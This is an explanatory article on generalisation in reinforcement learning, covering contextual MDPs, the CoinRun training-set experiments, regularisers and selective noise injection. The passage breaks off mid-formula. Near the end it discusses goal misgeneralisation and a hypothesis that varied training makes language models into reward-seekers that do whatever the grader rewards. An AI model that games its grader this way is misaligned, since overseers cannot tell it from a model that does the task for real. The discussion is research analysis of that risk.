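# Generalisation in reinforcement learning: regularisation, options and tests on unseen environments and partners

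## How a policy can overfit, and how a test reveals it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. Generalisation is how well the agent performs when its surroundings change, such as in a new game level, on a real road after training in simulation, or with an unfamiliar partner. For a long time, researchers seldom tested for it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that much research tested agents in the same environment they had trained in, while the rest of machine learning routinely kept test data separate from training data. Agents that scored well this way often failed when a new random seed changed the starting conditions.

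### Learning from reward

As an invented example, an agent in a maze sees the walls directly around it and can step forward, turn left or turn right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, which ends the episode, and no reward for anything else. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action using its policy, the rule that links observations to actions (here a neural network). The environment then returns a new observation and a reward. Most policies are partly random, in that they give each action a probability and then draw one.

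The total reward in an episode is the return. Many algorithms discount it, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ to the power t, where γ is a number at or slightly below 1. Training then aims to maximise the expected return of the policy π:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over everything random in the policy and the environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so shorter routes score a little higher. With γ at 1, the formula gives the undiscounted total.

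A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its current policy. A square beside the exit has a value close to 1, and a square deep in a dead end has a lower value.

Policy-gradient methods improve the policy directly. The agent plays some episodes, and the algorithm then nudges the network's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. On its own this is a noisy way to learn. An agent that blunders at five junctions and still stumbles on the exit will have all five blunders reinforced. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training a second network, the critic, to estimate the value function, while the policy itself is the actor. After each step the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected:

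advantage ≈ r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the old state, s′ the new one and V the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic puts a junction at 0.50 and the square to its left at 0.70. Turning left earns no immediate reward, so the advantage is 0 + 0.99 × 0.70 − 0.50, or about 0.19. That is positive, and the update makes a left turn more likely at that junction.

This policy update does not depend on why left was the right way to go. If the agent only ever trains in one maze, the sequence "left, right, right, left" earns the full return, and a network that has memorised those turns cannot increase its return by learning to find exits. The same can happen with twenty mazes if each has its own wall colour, because the network can memorise one list of turns for brown walls and another for grey. This is overfitting, which means that the policy fits details specific to its training data that are of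 no use elsewhere. An agent that has memorised turns and an agent that can search a maze may have identical returns in the training mazes, so we cannot tell them apart by their training scores.

### Contexts, and the gap between two sets of them

The standard mathematical model of a single environment, such as one maze, is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. To reason about a collection of environments, Kirk and colleagues use the contextual MDP, which Hallak and colleagues introduced in 2015. Each state in a contextual MDP has two parts, an underlying state and a context. The environment draws the context at the start of each episode, and it stays fixed until the episode ends, whatever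 actions the agent takes.

For the maze agent, the context is the layout, the wall colours and the exit's location, while the underlying state is the agent's position and heading. The context can affect the rewards, the transitions, the starting states and what the agent sees. Only the set of actions has to stay the same. In games where a program generates the levels, the context is often just the random seed given to that program.

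The agent cannot always observe the context. The maze agent, for example, sees only nearby walls and must work out the rest as it walks. Because the context can be hidden in this way, Murphy treats a contextual MDP as a special case of a partially observed MDP. The framework is still in use. *Before We Adapt* (2026) studies why learned models of an environment fail to carry over to new ones. It says most work on the problem builds on a similar notion of context, and it separates physical from behavioural context.

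A generalisation problem then needs a set of contexts for training, C_train, and a set for testing, C_test. Kirk and colleagues' definition allows the two sets to overlap. Typically, though, the agent meets none of the test contexts in training, as Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) describe in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*.

A test is zero-shot if the agent may not learn further once the test begins. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this restriction to distinguish the subject from transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning, which usually allow several practice episodes in the test context. The agent may still adapt within a single episode. For example, a policy with memory can avoid a corridor it has already tried and take another. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*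 (2025), the agent adapts by inferring the context from its recent observations and actions, without retraining at test time.

The generalisation gap is the difference between the two averages:

GenGap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test)

where J(π, C) is the expected return averaged over the contexts in C. If the maze returns are undiscounted, each average is simply the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the exit. Some invented agents show how the measure behaves.

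| Agent | Training mazes | Test mazes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises turns | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Searches, with some memorising | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Searches slowly | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Moves at random | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The random agent has the best gap but is useless, a weakness of the measure that Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the gap can also be zero because the test contexts happen to be easier, and that its size means little if rewards are on different scales in the training and test sets. They still think the gap could help someone choose an algorithm for a new problem. That person might prefer the slow searcher to the agent above it in the table, because its performance after deployment is less likely to fall far below its training performance. This argument assumes that a gap measured on mazes predicts the gap on other problems, which would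 need separate evidence. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents mainly by test return and reporting the gap beside it.

A remedy that cut the second agent's training score from 0.90 to 0.70 and left its test score at 0.60 would shrink the gap by two thirds, but the agent would solve no more new mazes than before. The remedy might still be useful if it combined well with another that raised the training score.

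### How new is a new maze?

The mildest test draws its contexts from the same distribution as the training set. For example, one program generates all the mazes, and the agent trains on five hundred of them and is tested on new ones. A large gap between training and test scores is good evidence of memorising, since the new mazes don't differ systematically from the old. The obvious cure is to add training mazes, because a separate list of turns for each becomes harder to store, while a general rule for searching takes no more room than before. Researchers at OpenAI used a game called CoinRun to measure how many levels this takes.

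A harsher test goes outside the training distribution, as when engineers train a robot's policy in simulation and then run it on a real machine. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test for environments whose features the experimenter can set directly. Suppose some training mazes are 5 to 15 squares wide and have no doors, while others have up to three doors but are always 5 squares wide. A test maze 10 squares wide without doors tests interpolation. One 12 squares wide with two doors tests combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has met both values but never together. One 30 squares wide tests extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard algorithm to behave correctly on values entirely outside its training, and think that success there will require something extra, such as built-in assumptions about how environments vary. An experimenter who controls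 only the random seed cannot set up these comparisons and can only vary the number of training levels.

Even a test in a familiar maze can reveal memorising. Weltevrede and colleagues call a test state reachable if some sequence of actions could have led to it during training. If the maze agent starts in a different corner of a maze it trained in, its starting state is reachable. A policy that acted optimally in every reachable state would pass such a test by definition. Ordinary training tends to fall well short of such a policy, because squares off the best route contribute little to the return once the agent has found that route. An agent that has learned only "left, right, right, left" from the old corner can't find its way from the new one, even though the maze hasn't changed.

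### Other agents as part of the environment

Now let a second agent into the maze, with a corridor so narrow that when the two meet each must step to one side. What happens next depends on both moves. Murphy writes down the transition function as it looks from the position of one player, and for two players, i and j, it comes to this:

T_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) × π_j(a_j | s), summed over the actions a_j

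The chance of landing in state s′ after one's own action a_i is an average over the co-player's possible actions, weighted by how likely its policy π_j is to take each one. Replacing the co-player can therefore change the transition function even if the layout of the environment stays the same. A co-player that is present with a fixed policy for the whole episode thus acts as a context, and one that the agent has never met is a new test context. Kirk and colleagues accept this mathematical equivalence but leave such problems out of their survey, arguing that the methods for them tend to be quite different and explicitly use the fact that the variation comes from other players.

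The equivalence also has a limit, which Littman (1994) identified in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In an ordinary MDP, any other agent is part of the environment and its behaviour is fixed, but real co-players may be learning too. Littman's alternative, the Markov game, has a set of players, each with its own actions and reward function, and a transition function that depends on all the players' actions. The players' rewards may coincide, conflict or do some of each. In the partially observed version, each player receives only its own observations. Information that only the other players observe is hidden from it, and some methods supply this hidden information to the learning algorithm during training but withhold it from the finished policy.

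Agents for such games need partners to train with, and these usually come from self-play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself; here the term also covers training against other agents that are learning at the same time. Self-play partners are always available and improve as the learner does, but they make learning less stable because each player's environment shifts as the others change.

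The greater problem for generalisation is that self-play may provide few kinds of co-player. Two maze agents that learn together might settle on always passing on the left. Passing on the right would have worked equally well, so nothing corrects the habit, and their return in training is perfect. If either agent is then paired with a stranger who keeps to the right, they block each other. The agent has overfitted to its partner, as the solitary agent overfitted to a layout. Many self-play algorithms draw opponents from a population of policies, a setup that Zhang and colleagues take as the common framework for the whole family. This widens the set of training contexts, but how far depends on how much the policies differ, and all of them may have picked up the same habit.

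### Regularisation and options

One response to overfitting is to leave the agent's structure alone and make memorising harder. Regularisation is any change to training meant to stop a network from fitting details peculiar to its training data. Most of the standard forms come from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples:

- A weight penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimises, so that a rule needing large weights must earn its keep.
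- Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which makes it risky for a decision to hang on one unit that detects brown walls.
- Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output by the mean and spread of the current batch of examples; it mainly steadies training, but the batches vary, and this adds some noise.
- Data augmentation alters the observations in ways that should not affect the right action, for instance by recolouring the walls.
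- An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions, and so keeps it from settling too early on one.

For the agent that tells its mazes apart by colour, recolouring is the most direct of these methods because it removes the cue, though this depends on someone knowing which cue to remove. The entropy bonus makes the agent sometimes stray from its route, so it sees more of the maze. In supervised learning, the training data stay the same whatever the network does, but a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data by acting. Any regulariser that disturbs the policy during training therefore also changes what the policy will learn from next. Kirk and colleagues note that even the timing of data augmentation matters for this reason.

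Another response is to change what the agent chooses between. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a course of action with an initiation set, the states where the option may start; a policy, which selects actions while the option runs; and a termination condition, the probability of stopping in each state. The paper's example is opening a door. The option is available wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. A higher-level policy selects an option, which runs until it terminates, and then selects another. Single actions count as options that last one step, so an agent can mix the two freely.

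Sutton and colleagues wanted options for planning and learning over longer stretches of time within one MDP. Options might also carry over to new environments, because some behaviours work the same way in many of them. How to open a door, for example, does not depend on which maze the door is in. An agent that can already open doors and follow corridors when it enters an unfamiliar maze only has to work out the order in which to use these behaviours, which is a much smaller problem than choosing every step and turn afresh.

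Whether options work this well depends on how the agent got them. A door-opening option learned only on brown doors may fail on a grey one, because an option can overfit just as a whole policy can. The higher-level policy can also overfit, by learning the sequence "corridor, door, door, corridor" for the brown maze as readily as the original agent learned its four turns.

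## CoinRun: how many training levels are enough

An agent can memorise twenty mazes, so the obvious remedy is to train it on more. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) at the AI company OpenAI built a video game, CoinRun, to measure how many more it needs. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on levels they had not seen. Agents with one widely used type of network still overfitted slightly at 16,000 levels. Earlier research on transferring skills to new environments had used far smaller training sets.

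### The game and its levels

In CoinRun, the agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles lie in between, and touching one kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. An episode ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

The agent sees a colour picture, 64 pixels square and centred on the character. A single picture doesn't show how fast the character is moving, which matters for timing a jump, so the game paints two small squares in the corner of each picture to indicate horizontal and vertical speed. The researchers also tried giving the agent several recent pictures at once, or a network with memory. Both methods worked, but agents that used them generalised less well.

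A program builds each level from a random seed, so the seed is the context. The program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and tall they are, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level. With 2³² possible seeds, or about 4.3 billion, an experimenter can make a training set of almost any size and still have plenty of levels left for testing. Both sets come from the same distribution, which makes this the mildest kind of generalisation test. Cobbe and colleagues designed the game to be easy enough for existing algorithms to learn near-optimal play on every level, given enough levels and time, so that a low test score would point to overfitting and not to a game that was too hard for the agent.

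The researchers trained nine agents for each type of network. Eight had fixed sets of levels, and each episode used a level drawn at random from the agent's set. The ninth got a fresh seed for each episode, so it played about two million different levels, none of them test levels. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and calculated each final score from 10,000 episodes. The test was zero-shot, meaning that agents had no practice on the test levels. An earlier benchmark built on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games also kept training and test levels apart, but let agents practise on the test levels for up to a million steps.

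Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, regardless of the size of its training set. If episodes were about equally long for all agents, the agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times. A larger training set therefore gives an agent more variety but less practice on each level.

The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much a single update can change the policy. The discount factor γ was 0.999. A good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, and with γ at 0.99, the reward for a coin 500 steps away would be discounted to less than a hundredth of its full value.

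The two networks differ mainly in depth. Both are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the picture to detect local patterns. Nature-CNN has three convolutional layers and dates from a 2015 paper in the journal *Nature* on agents that play Atari games. IMPALA-CNN comes from IMPALA, a 2018 training system. It is deeper and uses residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their output to their input. This makes a deep network easier to train.

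### Scores on old and new levels

The scores below are percentages of levels solved, averaged over the five repetitions.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN: train | Test | Gap | IMPALA-CNN: train | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
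| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unbounded | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

With 100 training levels, Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN both solve over 99% of the levels they trained on and about two thirds of new ones. With more levels, IMPALA-CNN does better than Nature-CNN on new ones. After training on 500 levels, it solves 99.16% of those levels and 80.25% of new ones. After training on 16,000, it solves 98.04% and 97.77%. That last score is about half a percentage point below what the same network reaches with unlimited levels, which is within the variation between repetitions. Several thousand levels are therefore enough for IMPALA-CNN, and going from 8,000 to 16,000 adds less than half a point. Nature-CNN would still gain from more levels.

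These results also show why the gap is a poor way to compare agents. Nature-CNN at 16,000 levels has a slightly smaller gap than IMPALA-CNN at 4,000, 1.66 against 1.83. But Nature-CNN solves 87.58% of new levels and IMPALA-CNN solves 95.87%, so Nature-CNN fails three times as many. Most of those failures have little to do with memorising, because Nature-CNN also fails 10.76% of the levels it trained on. Even with unlimited levels, where there is no fixed set to memorise, it solves only about 90% of them.

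Nature-CNN also gained less from the extra levels than its shrinking gap suggests. The gap shrank by 25.65 points between 500 and 16,000 levels, but only 17.04 of those points came from solving more of the new levels. The other 8.61 came from solving fewer of the training levels.

Instead of using a fixed training set, a researcher could compare how fast agents learn when every level is new. Agents can't overfit then, and IMPALA-CNN is again well ahead. Cobbe and colleagues consider this a reasonable substitute but prefer fixed sets, because well-chosen settings, such as a better learning rate, can speed up training without improving generalisation. A larger network they tried, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer, did better still, but returns diminished beyond that size.

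### Regularisers on 500 levels

CoinRun can generate new levels with almost no effort, but a designer with a few hundred hand-built levels can't easily make thousands more. Cobbe and colleagues therefore fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried the standard regularisers from supervised learning. Few researchers had used these in deep reinforcement learning, presumably because a regulariser seems useless when the training and test sets are identical. One exception was a 2018 study by Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, who found that a weight penalty and dropout helped Atari-playing agents.

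The agents in this comparison used IMPALA-CNN. They solved 80.25% of new levels after training on 500 levels and 98.29% after training on unlimited levels, so agents trained on 500 had room to improve by about 18 percentage points.

A weight penalty and dropout both narrowed the gap noticeably. The best penalty multiplied the squared weights by 10⁻⁴, and the best dropout rate switched off a tenth of the units. Agents with dropout learned more slowly, so they trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as the others, but dropout still had the smaller effect.

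For data augmentation, the researchers covered several rectangles in each picture with random colours, so that an agent couldn't rely on a particular patch of background to recognise a level. Engineers who train robots in simulation use a similar method, called domain randomisation, to prepare them for the real world. Batch normalisation, applied after every convolutional layer, also gave a clear improvement. At test time the network used running averages from training, because there was no training batch to take statistics from.

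Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these. In some runs, the game replaced the agent's action with a random one with probability ε at each step. In others, the entropy bonus was raised above the usual 0.01. Both methods gave a similar boost. These runs lasted 512 million steps and those with the weight penalty lasted 256 million, so the comparison is not quite even, but dropout also had 512 million steps and did worse.

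It isn't obvious why random actions work so well. They take the agent to places it would otherwise skip, and a memorised sequence of moves stops working once some of the moves change. Yet Zhang, Vinyals and others had found in 2018 that similar measures, such as random starting positions, often failed to stop agents from memorising simple mazes. An agent that has learned a whole map can perhaps recover from a random step by looking up its new position on that map. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary widely between environments and to be smaller in games that already contain a lot of chance.

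Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the weight penalty improved performance on new levels only slightly over the best of them alone, which suggests that they address much the same weakness. Adding random actions or a high entropy bonus to the other regularisers also helped little, and the researchers could not identify why.

The ranking of methods comes from one fixed set of 500 levels, with three to five runs per setting, so small differences between methods may not hold elsewhere. Dropout and batch normalisation disturb the policy while it gathers its training data. Later researchers designed selective noise injection and information bottlenecks partly to avoid this side effect.

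### Games that require memory

The number of training levels needed also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other games, this time adding an LSTM to IMPALA-CNN so that it could carry information from one time step to the next.

RandomMazes looks much simpler than CoinRun. Each level is a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. The agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it and has 500 steps to find the goal. After 256 million steps of training, the scores were as follows.

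| Training mazes | Train | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.09 | 68.13 | 23.96 |
| 4,000 | 92.94 | 77.79 | 15.15 |
| 16,000 | 99.19 | 87.49 | 11.70 |
| 64,000 | 98.64 | 97.71 | 0.93 |
| 128,000 | 99.06 | 99.10 | −0.04 |

With 16,000 levels, the CoinRun agent had practically no gap left between training and test performance, while the maze agent still had a gap of almost 12 points. The maze agent needed about 64,000 mazes to match the CoinRun agent's score of 97.77. Memory may explain the difference, because an agent in a maze has to remember where it has been, and the researchers were unsure how well an LSTM suits that task. CoinRun agents with memory had also generalised less well than those without it. Visual complexity doesn't explain the difference, since the mazes are visually plain and shrinking the picture led to similar overfitting. The experiment changed both the game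 and the network, so it can't separate their effects.

The other game, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins over a larger level. Each coin gives a reward of 1, and collecting all of them gives another 9. This game is much harder, and the agents trained for two billion steps. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.04 on those levels and 2.22 on new ones. With 25,600 training levels, the averages were 12.23 and 12.21, leaving almost no gap. The agents still kept improving as the training set grew. With unlimited levels they scored 15.89 on new ones, 30% more than with 25,600, so a small gap does not show that adding levels will no longer help.

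The training score also rose over this range, from 12.23 to 15.96. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the spread of difficulty among the levels. A larger set contains more easy levels, where an agent can learn skills that it then uses on hard ones.

### Moving the coin

All CoinRun levels have one thing in common, which is that the coin is at the right-hand end. An agent can therefore get a perfect score without paying any attention to the coin, as long as it keeps moving right and stays alive. Call this policy π_right, and call one that looks for the coin π_coin. If they are equally good at avoiding obstacles, then

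J(π_right, C) = J(π_coin, C)

for any set of levels C that the standard generator can produce. This holds for training levels and for test levels, so both policies have the same gap and the same test score. A test score of 97.77% shows that an agent can finish unfamiliar levels, but it can't show which of the two policies the agent has learned. Adding levels from the same generator won't help either, even if the supply is unlimited.

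Telling the policies apart requires moving the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using the version of CoinRun in Procgen, OpenAI's later suite of sixteen games. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, using PPO and an IMPALA-style network without memory. Every training level had the coin in its usual place against the end wall. In the test levels, they put the coin at a random spot that the character could reach.

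The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. The reward was correct throughout, since agents received it only for reaching the coin. By contrast, an agent that runs into the first unfamiliar obstacle has failed to generalise its capabilities, which is the failure Cobbe and colleagues had measured.

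Some agents do pick up the moved coin, because it happens to lie in their path. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent with the same amount of training collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent managed 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference could reflect better survival, as an agent that avoids monsters and lava passes more coins. The standard agent did not seek out the coin, and if it missed the coin it kept going right. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

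The agent's critic hadn't learned to value the coin either. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, which suggests that the critic had learned to value the end wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable to test whether the policy had learned to seek it too. If it had, the character should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead it ran straight through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before that point. The policy had apparently learned to go right.

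"Pursuing the wrong goal" is an interpretation of what the agent does, and Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for it. For a recorded path τ through the environment, they compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over fixed rules d

Here η is the weight given in advance to each goal or rule. The probability p_agent is high if some goal explains the path well, and p_device is high if some simple rule for reacting to the surroundings does. Goal misgeneralisation means that the test return is low but p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device.

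They checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. One path led efficiently to the goal's former location. The negative logarithm of its probability was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the rule explanation. Lower values mean a better fit, so the definition counts this path as goal-directed. Another path imitated an agent that had memorised a single route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. Its values were 72 and 69, which slightly favour the rule explanation. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the diagnosis depends on watching what the agents do.

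When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000), the agents became much better at going for it in the test levels, and a higher percentage helped further. This is an easier test than the original one, because the agents have already seen levels with a randomly placed coin during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They then trained an agent with the coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level, and it could find coins anywhere.

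The same kind of variety helped less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agent still went to the corner when they moved the cheese. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agent got better at mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. There seems to be no general rule for how much the goal's position must vary.

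Agents can also follow misleading cues other than position. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. Either choice was consistent with its training. In a further game, opening chests earned a reward and collecting keys did not, but each chest needed a key. An agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them where they were plentiful, and put off opening the last chests to do so. Collecting keys had never matched the reward perfectly, but it was useful for opening chests and easier than opening them.

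Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent is likely to learn such a substitute when the substitute correlates with the reward during training and is easier to learn than the intended goal. "Go right" meets both conditions in CoinRun. To prevent this, a designer has to notice the correlation and break it in at least some training levels. The 2023 follow-up describes an algorithm, ACE, that tries to get round this requirement. Its agent learned to go for the moved coin without being given the reward in the new levels, but it continued to learn in those levels, so the result is not zero-shot.

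### What varied training selects for

The moved-coin result fits a simple account of how reinforcement learning changes behaviour. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this account on language models using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait goes together with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. The paper's simplest experiment uses a small table of prompts and possible answers, with each answer marked as having a trait or not. With the reward function held fixed, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with reward and less common when it was negatively correlated, as the equation predicts. By this account, training reinforced "go right" because going right always accompanied the reward in the original levels,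 and moving some of the coins weakened that correlation.

Varying the training as much as possible, the obvious lesson here, could have an unwelcome effect in more capable systems. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model works out what will earn reward and does that.

CoinRun's training schedule helps explain why this might happen. An agent trained on 100 levels plays each one about 20,000 times, so a trick that works in only one level can be reinforced many times. With 16,000 levels, the agent plays each one about 125 times, while a habit that works in every level is still useful in every episode. Training on more varied levels would likewise favour a habit of working out what earns reward.

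*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a toy model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even if it was very rare beforehand. The variety needed follows roughly a power law in how rare the reasoning was at the start. A toy model can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens in real training. Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a way to investigate such questions in Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their mathematical framework measures which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

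The CoinRun agents were not reward-seekers in this sense, as their networks only turned a picture into a choice of action. A language model, however, can reason about how its answers will be graded. Training it on a wider range of tasks would weaken habits that earn reward in only a few of them, much as moving the coin weakened "go right". It would not weaken a habit of doing whatever the grader rewards, because that habit earns reward in every task. Wherever the grader rewards exactly what the designers want, a model with this habit gets the same return as one that does the task for its own sake, so testing on more tasks of the same kind can't distinguish the two.

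## Regularisers redesigned for reinforcement learning

On CoinRun, dropout helped less than a weight penalty, even with twice the training time. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, trace this weakness to the noise dropout adds. Unlike an image classifier, an agent gathers its own training data, so noise in its actions also affects what it learns from. Igl and colleagues therefore kept the noise only in the part of training where it regularises. They also adapted the information bottleneck, another regulariser from supervised learning, which limits how much of each picture the agent's decisions can depend on.

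### Where the noise does harm

PPO plays a batch of episodes and then makes several updates from it. After the first update the policy has changed, so the batch no longer shows exactly what the current policy would do. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each action's contribution by an importance weight, which is the action's probability under the current policy π divided by its probability under the policy that acted:

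w = π(a | s) / π_act(a | s)

Leaving aside PPO's limit on large changes, the update to the policy follows the gradient

G(π_act, π, V) = E[ Σ w × ∇log π(a | s) × (r + γV(s′) − V(s)) ]

The sum runs over the steps of an episode. The term ∇log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of action a, and the last bracket is the advantage. Dropout can disturb π_act, π and V.

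Noise in π_act worsens the data the agent collects. If dropout switches off the units that detect a pit, the character walks into it, the episode ends, and the agent learns nothing about the rest of the level.

The noise distorts the importance weight because it differs between acting and updating. Suppose the network gave "jump" a probability of 0.5 when the character acted. During the update, dropout switches off other units, and the same network gives "jump" 0.8 for the same picture. The weight is now 1.6, although the agent has learned nothing in between. PPO typically ignores increases in the weight beyond about 1.2, so if the jump was good, the agent learns nothing from it in this step. If the jump was bad, PPO applies the full weight of 1.6 and lowers the jump's probability too much.

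The advantage is calculated from the critic's estimates, so noise in those estimates makes the advantage noisy. In the earlier maze example, the advantage of turning left was about 0.19. If dropout can move each of the critic's two estimates by 0.1, the advantage could be anything from −0.01 to 0.39, and some updates would discourage the correct turn. The critic also learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, so the noise makes its training less stable.

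### Selective noise injection

The remedy, selective noise injection, requires a way to suspend a regulariser's noise. With batch normalisation, the network can use its running averages, as it does at test time. With dropout, Igl and colleagues switched off one random set of units and kept it fixed for all the updates from a batch, which gave better results than leaving every unit on. A bar over a symbol means its noise is suspended. The policy π̄ still draws its actions at random, but the same picture now always gives the same action probabilities.

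Training then goes as follows. The agent gathers data with the noise-free acting policy, π̄_act. The algorithm calculates the advantages with the noise-free critic, V̄. From the same data, it works out one gradient for the noise-free policy and another for the noisy one, and mixes them:

G_SNI = λ × G(π̄_act, π̄, V̄) + (1 − λ) × G(π̄_act, π, V̄)

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. In the first term, the policy that acted and the policy being updated treat noise the same way, so the importance weights vary only because of changes to the parameters. Igl and colleagues expect this to matter most early in training, before the network has learned to compensate for noise. The second term regularises by requiring the policy to choose well with the noise on. Its importance weights are still noisy, but its data and advantages are not. Setting λ to 0.5 gives the two terms equal weight, and setting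 it to 1 drops the noisy policy.

### An information bottleneck for an agent

Early in training, an agent has seen little beyond the first few screens of its levels and the critic's estimates are still poor, so accidental patterns are common in the data. Igl and colleagues wanted a regulariser that would push the network towards general features even then, and they chose one that penalises the amount of information the network uses. Telling 500 levels apart takes about nine bits, while detecting whether there is a pit ahead takes one. If either would produce the right jump, the penalty should lead the network to detect the pit rather than identify the level.

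In a classifier, the bottleneck is a layer that turns the input x into a random code z. An encoder p(z | x) gives the distribution of codes for each input, and a decoder q(y | z) predicts the label y from the code alone. Training minimises

L = E[ −log q(y | z) + β × KL( p(z | x) ‖ q(z) ) ]

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of codes for this input is from a fixed reference distribution q(z), usually a standard normal. If every input produced the reference distribution, the KL term would be zero and the code would contain no information about the input.

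For a code with a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

KL = ½ (m² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero for a code with m = 0 and σ = 1, and about 3.8 for one with m = 2 and σ = 0.1, which is easy to distinguish from the codes of other inputs. On average, the penalty is at least as large as the information that the code carries about the input, so reducing the penalty compresses the input.

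An agent has no correct labels, and Igl and colleagues got round this by reinterpreting the policy gradient. The gradient makes each action more likely in proportion to its advantage, much as a classifier learns from labels when some examples count more than others. The action takes the place of the label and the advantage becomes the weight. Formally, they define a distribution over states and actions,

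p(s, a) = ρ(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a) / Z

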